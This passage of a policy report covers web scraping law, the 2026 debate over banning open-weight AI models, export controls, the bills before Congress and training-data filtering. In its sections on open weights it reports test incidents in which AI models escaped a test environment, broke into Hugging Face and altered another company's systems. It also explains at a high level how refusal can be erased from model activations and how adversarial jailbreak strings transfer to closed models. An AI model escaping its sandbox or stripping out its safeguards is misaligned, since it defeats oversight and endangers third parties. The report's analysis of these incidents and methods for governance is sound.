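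Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose human readers. In late 2025, the business-school researchers Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman compared large news publishers that barred AI crawlers in robots.txt with similar ones that did not. They estimated that blocking cut total traffic by 23 per cent and human traffic by 14 per cent. Some of the drop in total traffic is the intended loss of crawler visits. The loss of human readers is harder to explain, and because publishers chose whether to block, part of the gap may come from other differences between them.

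Google has had the same difficulties protecting its own pages from scrapers. In January 2025 it launched SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a small program that their browser must run before it gets any search results. Google says this stopped SerpApi, a Texas company of about 42 people that sells Google's results to other businesses, but that SerpApi quickly found a way round it. That September Google stopped letting visitors request 100 results at once. Semrush, which sells data to marketers, said its cost for a full set of results rose tenfold. A competitor, DataForSEO, built a workaround that Google closed within five days, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Few other site owners could keep up such a contest. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, thought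 Google was having more success with technical measures than in court.

### What American courts allow

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Ohm considered too broad, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it, and also lets victims sue. LinkedIn relied on the Act in 2017 to demand that hiQ Labs stop copying public LinkedIn profiles, which hiQ analysed to tell employers about their staff's skills and plans. hiQ sued to keep its access.

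In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ. The judges distinguished computers that are open to everyone from computers that require permission. Anyone with a browser can read a public web page, so nobody can access one "without authorization". On this reading, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is about breaking in, and a company that wants its protection has to put up something like a password. The ruling was provisional. Because hiQ faced going out of business, it had to raise only "serious questions" to keep its access while the case continued. A related appeal, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns AI agents that browse for a customer.

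People who cite hiQ as proof that scraping is legal in America tend to leave out that the company still lost. The trial court decided that LinkedIn's user agreement forbade scraping and fake accounts. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports that the parties settled soon afterwards, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. According to ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), hiQ also had to stop scraping LinkedIn permanently and delete its code, data and algorithms.

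The same judge, Edward Chen, reached the opposite result in a contract case in January 2024. Meta had sued Bright Data, which sells scraping tools and scraped data, for breaking the terms of Facebook and Instagram. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, Chen found that those terms governed "your use" of Meta's products, and that collecting public pages without logging in does not count as use. Courthouse News reported that Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Together, Chen's rulings make the login the practical boundary for scraping, which gives platforms a reason to put more of their pages behind a login.

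X, formerly Twitter, tried a similar contract claim against Bright Data, and Judge William Alsup dismissed it in 2024. He held that X did not own its users' posts, so it could not use its terms to claim control over copying that federal copyright law leaves to others. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* notes that he relied on a warning in the hiQ opinion about "information monopolies". X asked to amend its complaint, and the two companies reached a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*).

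Reddit has so far done better against Anthropic by alleging particular injuries. It sued in June 2025 over the use of its users' posts to train Claude, and its claims include strain on its servers and interference with its privacy promises to users. Anthropic argued that copyright law displaced these claims. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

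#### Digital locks again

The newest suits rely on section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks that had already troubled security researchers. Google sued SerpApi under it in December 2025, arguing that SearchGuard, which blocks automated visitors, was such a lock. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and SearchGuard guards results pages whether or not they contain any. Where the results did include a licensed picture, Google had not shown that the picture's owner had authorised the lock. She let Google amend its claim, but only for the pictures. In an August brief, SerpApi (2026) said the court had rightly refused to create a "general-purpose anti-scraping statute". On 9 November the judge dismissed the narrower claim too, and gave Google until 30 November to amend it or lose the case for good.

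Eleven days after the July ruling, a federal judge in Manhattan reached a different result about the same access control, SearchGuard. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, for scraping Reddit posts from Google's results, and the judge let most of the suit proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge saw no reason why an access control must keep everyone out, and compared SearchGuard to a door with face recognition that opens only for residents.

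The difference between the rulings can be explained by the complaints. Both rulings came before any evidence, when a judge takes the plaintiff's account as true, and Reddit had described the terms of its agreement with Google in detail that Google's complaint lacked. But that makes the protection of section 1201 depend partly on having a licensing contract, which large platforms have but small sites usually don't. The Manhattan ruling could also affect researchers. In 2024 the Copyright Office told them that switching IP addresses to avoid a limit on requests was probably not circumvention. SerpApi's alleged methods included this and the use of false browser names, and the judge thought they might well be circumvention.

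### Clearview and the European ban

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of photographs from websites and social media. It converts each face into a numerical code and sells police a service that matches a photograph of a stranger to other photographs of the same person, with links to their sources.

European regulators penalized Clearview under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), without needing a rule against scraping. The GDPR requires a legal basis for handling personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify people. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The penalties total about €96 million.

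The fines seem to have changed little. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the regulators have power over it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying that it had ignored the authorities. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, lost a dispute over jurisdiction before one tribunal, and won before a higher one in October 2025. A settlement enforceable in an American court had more practical effect. To end a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data, Clearview agreed in 2022 not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

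Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited marketing or using an AI system that creates or expands a face-recognition database by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers only this combination of technique and harm, so it does not apply to a newspaper that collects photographs of one politician, or a shop that scrapes a rival's prices. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude developers who collect faces to train a model that generates images of fictional people, because nobody can use the result to recognise a real person.

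In this report's terms, the ban is closer to a use-based rule than a capability-agnostic restriction, and it places almost no burden on search engines, archives and academics. It is unclear whether it stops the harm. Regulators have only been able to fine offenders since August 2025, by up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines on Clearview described above came earlier and under other laws, so they are not evidence of whether the new ban works. A company with no European assets can ignore the ban as easily as it ignored the GDPR. It probably matters more to companies inside the EU that might have copied Clearview's business.

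### Where the scraping went

Some scraping went to specialist vendors such as SerpApi, whose customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). A company that buys from such a vendor does not need its own crawler, and the site's owner never sees the company's name. Reddit had licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI and restricted other companies. It alleges in its suit that Perplexity therefore obtained the posts through SerpApi from Google's search pages. The judge accepted that this could have cost Reddit money, because Perplexity no longer had a reason to buy a licence.

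Scrapers blocked from a site can also take its content from public archives. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, from most of its site, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit content from there. Restricting scrapers thus led Reddit to block an archive it had previously welcomed. The block also had privacy implications, because an archive can keep posts that their writers have since deleted.

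Other buyers turned to licences, where the restrictions did part of what their supporters wanted. Between August 2023 and October 2024, Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that removed their bar on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith, and to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Publishers would have had less to sell if they could not refuse access. Not every removal was part of a deal, though. More than ten sites of the publisher Future dropped the restriction in May 2024, and its chief executive said that August that it had no partnership with OpenAI.

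Liu and colleagues found that a smaller group of sites, 79 of 40,455, explicitly allowed GPTBot. These included shops that may have wanted customers and popular right-wing misinformation sites that may have wanted influence. If careful publishers block crawlers while misinformation sites allow them, the restrictions could make training data worse as well as scarcer, but with so few sites this is only a possibility.

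### Who can still read the web

Large AI companies can pay for access to data. Longpre told 404 Media that the gap between companies able to license data and everyone else was "already starting to show". Small developers may have escaped some of the restrictions because site owners have never heard of their crawlers, but they lose that advantage when an owner blocks all crawlers by default. Google has the strongest position, since few sites are willing to block its search crawler. Luke Hogg and Tim Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worry that small publishers without the bargaining power to negotiate a deal could vanish from the data altogether. Even when a deal goes through, the payment goes to the site's owner, which in Reddit's case is not the people who wrote the posts.

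Academics and archivists usually cannot pay for access, and robots.txt has no standard way to distinguish them from a company. Site owners name Common Crawl's robot in their restrictions about as often as OpenAI's. Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes copies of the web for anyone to use. AI companies train on these copies, but researchers also depend on them. Liu and colleagues used them to reconstruct two years of robots.txt files. The same team could not test 1,487 of the 10,000 most popular sites for AI blocking, because those sites blocked its measuring program whatever name it used.

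Jo Levy lists other non-commercial scrapers, including groups that monitor hate speech and help prevent human trafficking. The sites these groups study can often block them. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly over the scraping behind its reports on hateful posts. A federal judge dismissed the suit the next year, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group needed eight months and a team of lawyers to win, resources a doctoral student would not have.

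The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers study their public data, but only for research into certain risks to European society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part because its terms banned such researchers from scraping. A historian who wants to preserve a local newspaper's website still depends on the newspaper's robots.txt, or its hosting company's default setting, allowing the crawler.

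## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw access to it, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer. Whether to restrict open-weight models became a major political question in the United States in July 2026, after a Chinese company announced one that came close to the best American models.

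### What publishing the weights changes

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and close accounts, but it cannot do this for copies that other people run. Those copies come with only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons.

Users can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple method. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step. The researchers recorded the activations of 13 open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless instructions, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. When they erased this component from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful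 requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well. Anyone who holds the weights can make the erasure permanent without further training.

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing the controls on an open-weight model sometimes takes only minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone but not that the instructions would have worked.

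A developer who discovers a flaw in a released open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Lawful users often value this permanence. For example, a hospital that builds a system on an open-weight model knows that the developer cannot alter or withdraw the hospital's copy.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model by measuring and changing its activations and by comparing the model before and after further training. They cannot inspect it as programmers inspect source code, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what the model will do, and most developers keep their training data private. Arditi and colleagues needed to measure and change activations for their research, which improved researchers' understanding of how refusal works but also gave everyone else a way to switch it off.

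### What a rule could forbid

People who talk about banning open weights may have any of five rules in mind.

| What the rule would forbid | Who would have to obey | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers in the country | Foreign developers and existing copies |
| Hosting the files, or running them for customers | Sites such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies | Private copies and foreign hosts |
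| Using open-weight models in business | Companies in the country | Criminals |
| Using Chinese models | Companies or individuals in the country | Equally capable models from elsewhere |
| Releasing a model that has failed a safety test | Developers who submit to the test | Developers abroad who refuse it |

A ban on publication, hosting or business use would be capability-agnostic if it covered every open-weight model. A ban on Chinese models depends on where the developer is based, which is weak evidence of what a model can do. Only the rule on failed tests is capability-based.

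### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that K3 placed first, second and third in three independent rankings. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, by training K3 on Fable's outputs. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the United States could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, the trade blacklist it had used against the spyware seller NSO Group. There were also reports that officials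 might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models.

Such a ban would not have addressed the alleged wrongdoing. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that the accusations concerned fraudulent access to an American company's service and smuggled chips. Moonshot could have done both and kept its weights secret. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that the company running the service is best placed to stop this because it can see the accounts, payments and pattern of questions. How much distillation helped is also uncertain. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and now works at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

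Industry responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said a broad community could find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not.

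On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was more worried that an authoritarian government would train a more powerful model than any American one and use it for war or repression, whether or not it published the weights.

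Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic and the signatories therefore agreed that a blanket ban was a bad idea, but they were much further apart on whether safety concerns should ever delay an open model's release. MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign succeeded too well. The administration was setting up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, and the review apparently left out open-weight ones. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt the model from the testing that its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1,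 had needed. During a security test, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems.

#### Who would profit

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Free models threaten companies that charge for access. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' public positions.

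Amodei's proposed limits on chips and distillation would directly hinder Anthropic's competitors. The mandatory testing he proposes would also bind Anthropic, though a large company can more easily absorb the cost, and he would exempt less capable models entirely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without them.

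The letter's signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers for the same purpose, so free models increase demand for what they sell.

Ball argues against open weights on economic rather than safety grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Stout replies that customers will pay for a better product if it is worth the price, and that Linux copied many functions of Windows and became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. Linux is an imperfect comparison because its developers never had to recover the cost of training a new frontier model every few months.

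### Attackers and defenders

One of the best arguments for open weights comes from Hugging Face's response to an attack by closed models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because the records contained real attack commands and the companies running the models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Uren, this let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

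Attackers benefit from the same lack of supervision. Within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. Hugging Face could also have used a hosted model if somebody had verified its identity in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to their strongest hacking models through the Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. But these programmes favour well-known organisations, and a small hospital is unlikely to have arranged access before an attack.

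The balance between attack and defence probably differs between computing and biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Software makers can sometimes release a fix within days, although GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited even that short delay. Astral Codex Ten expects criminal hacking with open models to cost billions of dollars, but thinks governments would step in long before it caused a collapse. It finds bioterrorism scarier, but is somewhat reassured that most bioterrorists are bad at it. Their incompetence is less reassuring if a model can supply the skill they lack.

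Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to determine whether access helps attackers or defenders, but such tests can settle only part of the question. A laboratory can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but not how many hospitals will use the same model to find flaws in their own systems or how soon they will install the fixes.

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have made many countries safer. The comparison is loose, because nobody can copy a gun for free. His other example, images of child sexual abuse, is closer because these are also files. The law has not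 eliminated them, but it keeps them off ordinary websites.

MacCarthy also argues that most people would need Hugging Face to obtain the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, all of which are subject to American law. This is more convincing for the largest models, which need servers that few people own, so someone with a forbidden copy would still have to rent them. But to enforce the ban, a cloud company would have to find out what its customers were running, which many lawful customers would resent, and a determined group could rent from a company abroad. A hosting ban would therefore mostly stop casual users, as removing models from popular sites already does.

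Officials would also need a legal basis. Stout explains that putting a company on the Entity List restricts exports to it but does not stop Americans from downloading its model. US export rules generally do not cover freely published software. The law granting emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Officials have more power over government purchasing and over commercial services, as when they restricted the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

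In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models but not for open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's view that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

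Congress could go further, but developers would probably sue on free-speech grounds, as Bernstein did over encryption. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a limit on expression before publication, which American courts treat with particular suspicion.

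#### Foreign supply and China's own limits

Foreign supply undermined the encryption controls, and it is a greater problem here because many of the leading open-weight models are already Chinese. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would send governments, universities and startups to Chinese models. In the formula for harm averted, d would be high from the start.

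In July, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Uren finds this plausible because the government is unlikely to tolerate for long a supply of dangerous models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Until now, Chinese companies have had good reasons to publish their models. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in 2025 that being open was necessary to persuade people abroad to use the company's models.

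If both governments restricted the same dangerous models, users would have far fewer alternatives. The supply would then be more like that of methamphetamine ingredients, which came from nine factories, although developers in other countries could still fill part of the gap. Despite the reported restrictions, Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

### The June directive against Anthropic

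The administration's most drastic intervention came a month before the dispute over K3 and affected closed-weight models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. It describes the directive as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

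The concern was about capability, but the department used export law, which governs transfers to foreigners. The rule therefore restricted access by nationality, even though a jailbreak works equally well for an American. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for American customers, to whom the order did not apply.

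CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* observes that officials can err by controlling too little or too much. This directive did both on paper, since it would have let an American criminal keep using the models while cutting off a Canadian hospital. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the rule locked out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, because some foreign-born staff have become American citizens.

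The shutdown lasted 18 days before the department reversed its decision. The reversal fully restored access, so the mistake was easier to correct than a mistaken release of weights would be.

#### Did it drive users to Chinese models?

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, says the shutdown boosted Chinese developers of open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar argument. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, and advertised that its customers would not face borders. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard such announcements as responses to American policy. The timing and advertising of GLM 5.2 may have been a response, but a model like it takes much longer than a day to build, so Z.ai must have started work well before the directive.

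They also cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the directive, which was issued weeks before the article appeared. If the share had grown steadily for 18 months, it would have gained a little over three percentage points a month, so an extra two points during the shutdown would have been normal.

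The two percentages also measure slightly different things, since one covers all traffic and the other only the top models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so their choices are a poor guide to those of a bank or ministry with a long contract. Price is another explanation, as R Street puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost.

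Neither article reports how many customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before 12 June moved to Chinese models, or how many came back in July, and a proper test would need those figures. The shutdown may have had a slower effect, because a foreign government that saw American models disappear overnight has a reason to avoid depending on them. The American defence contractor Palantir advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The advice is evidence of concern about dependence, but not of how many customers followed it.

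### Tests and the bills in Congress

MacCarthy would let a government ban an open-weight model only after the model had failed a safety test. This rule would leave most open models unrestricted, but it requires a test for models that anyone can modify. Testers would have to remove the safeguards and train the model further on dangerous material, because a criminal could do the same. They would also have to guess how much money and skill the criminal has. If they tested only the version that the developer released, they would learn little about misuse.

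MacCarthy objects that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into a new model. This is true, but the company hosting a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the accounts responsible. An open-weight developer cannot do this once people have downloaded the model, so its safeguards have to be right before release.

Foreign developers might refuse the test. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too. MacCarthy proposes making tests a condition of selling or distributing any model in the United States. That should influence companies like Z.ai that want foreign users, but not a group that publishes a model anonymously. Testing also requires standards, and Axios reports that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its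 own models when Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones.

The main bills in Congress would put duties on the developers of the most advanced models, but they differ in how those duties would affect published weights.

| Bill | Main provisions | Probable effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before release, above a threshold of training compute | Developers would have to test before publishing |
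| FRONTIER Act | Public register of large developers, audits, incident reports | More information about developers, but little control over copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models | Publication might become impossible for covered models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power to stop dangerous models | Officials could stop a release or a host, but not private copies |

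Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 under which the Energy Department would test frontier AI models (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The U.S. Senate text also requires a plan that could lead to licensing. The bill's compute threshold would miss small models with dangerous skills, a weakness it shares with California's SB 1047.

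The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, developers would have to report several kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody had been harmed. The duty to report unauthorised access has little meaning for a company that releases its weights publicly.

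The AI Kill Switch Act may be the largest threat to open weights, although its purpose is to deal with models that escape control. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covers, unless Congress or the department makes an exception.

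Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. Their 19 November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists civil penalties, outside checks on companies' work, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but does not mention open weights. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. States could adopt stricter rules, so even a federal law that allowed open weights might not protect their developers in every state.

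Emergency powers work better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Officials can stop a hosted model once they have evidence of danger, but by then thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight one. The draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers has the same problem. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would limit government action to imminent and catastrophic risks, and it would be difficult to prove that a file nobody has yet downloaded poses an imminent risk.

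Senators have discussed both a broader power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 16 September, ARI and other groups urged the Senate to make independent testing mandatory. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

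### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers could also make an open model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, where someone can recover it. If the developer removes documents containing that knowledge before training, much less should be recoverable. Anyone could still download the model, and the developer would not need to monitor how people used it.

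In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

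The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or connected a search tool. A criminal who already had the right documents could therefore still get help understanding them. The models were also small, and the researchers measured their knowledge with test questions as a proxy for the real danger. They did not test whether a novice could make a pathogen with the models' help.

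Anthropic's researchers obtained a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used an automatic classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not noticeably fall. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so it is hard to predict how much filtering would reduce the harmful knowledge of a far more capable model.

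The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, and that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations. K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in early December on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

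Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Making a pathogen requires particular facts and laboratory methods, many of which appear in specialised documents. Hacking mostly requires understanding code and noticing mistakes in it, which a model learns from ordinary programming material. Removing enough of that material to prevent hacking might also ruin the model's ability to program.

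Filtering also has drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 because it could interpret real attack commands, and a model that had not been trained on such commands would have been less useful. The drawbacks are probably smaller in biology, because few people outside specialised laboratories need a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

### Safety research that needs the weights

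Researchers can query a hosted model but usually cannot see what happens inside it, so a ban on publishing weights would leave much work like that of Arditi and colleagues to the companies that own the models.

Research on open models also helps outsiders find flaws in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to construct strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. The companies learned of a weakness they had to defend against, though attackers learned of it too.

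Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) give some idea of the scale of such research in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They examined more than 250 scientific publications whose methods required access to weights and sorted them into seven kinds of use. The study covers science generally and includes only work that needed weights, so it does not measure what share of safety research would be impossible without access to weights.

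The damage to research would depend heavily on which rule a government chose. A ban on publishing any weights would stop new open models of every size, though researchers could keep the old ones. A ban on Chinese models would remove many of the strongest open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing them would be a "big problem for doing research". A ban on models that fail a safety test would remove only the most dangerous ones, which safety researchers particularly want to study. A government could let approved laboratories keep them, but someone would again have to decide who counts as a researcher.

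*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a compromise in which large developers would have to publish small versions of their closed models, trained in a similar way, so that outsiders could study their internal workings without receiving the full capabilities. Universities could afford to run these small models. However, a small model might not behave like the large one, so finding no problems in it would not guarantee that the large one was safe.

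## Closing or limiting fine-tuning and model-building access

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can still let customers fine-tune the model through an API. Because the company trains and runs each customer's copy on its own computers, it can inspect the training examples, test the copy and switch it off.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted what outsiders could do with their closed models. OpenAI began shutting down its self-serve fine-tuning service, without giving a safety reason in its notice. Anthropic, citing safety, limited how much its best public model would help people build language models.

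### From upload to hosted model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers fine-tune a model. They write a file of sample prompts, each paired with the answer they want, and upload it. Then they create a job by choosing a base model, the file and a training method. Training takes minutes or hours and adjusts the weights of a copy of the base model so that its answers become more like the samples. The customer then receives an identifier for the new model and includes it in each request. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and recommends starting with fifty.

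The company can intervene at every step.

| Step | What the customer does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Opens an account | Check who the customer is, or refuse |
| Upload | Sends the examples | Scan them for harmful material |
| Training | Starts the job | Mix in examples of safe behaviour |
| Before use | Waits | Test the new model and withhold it if it fails |
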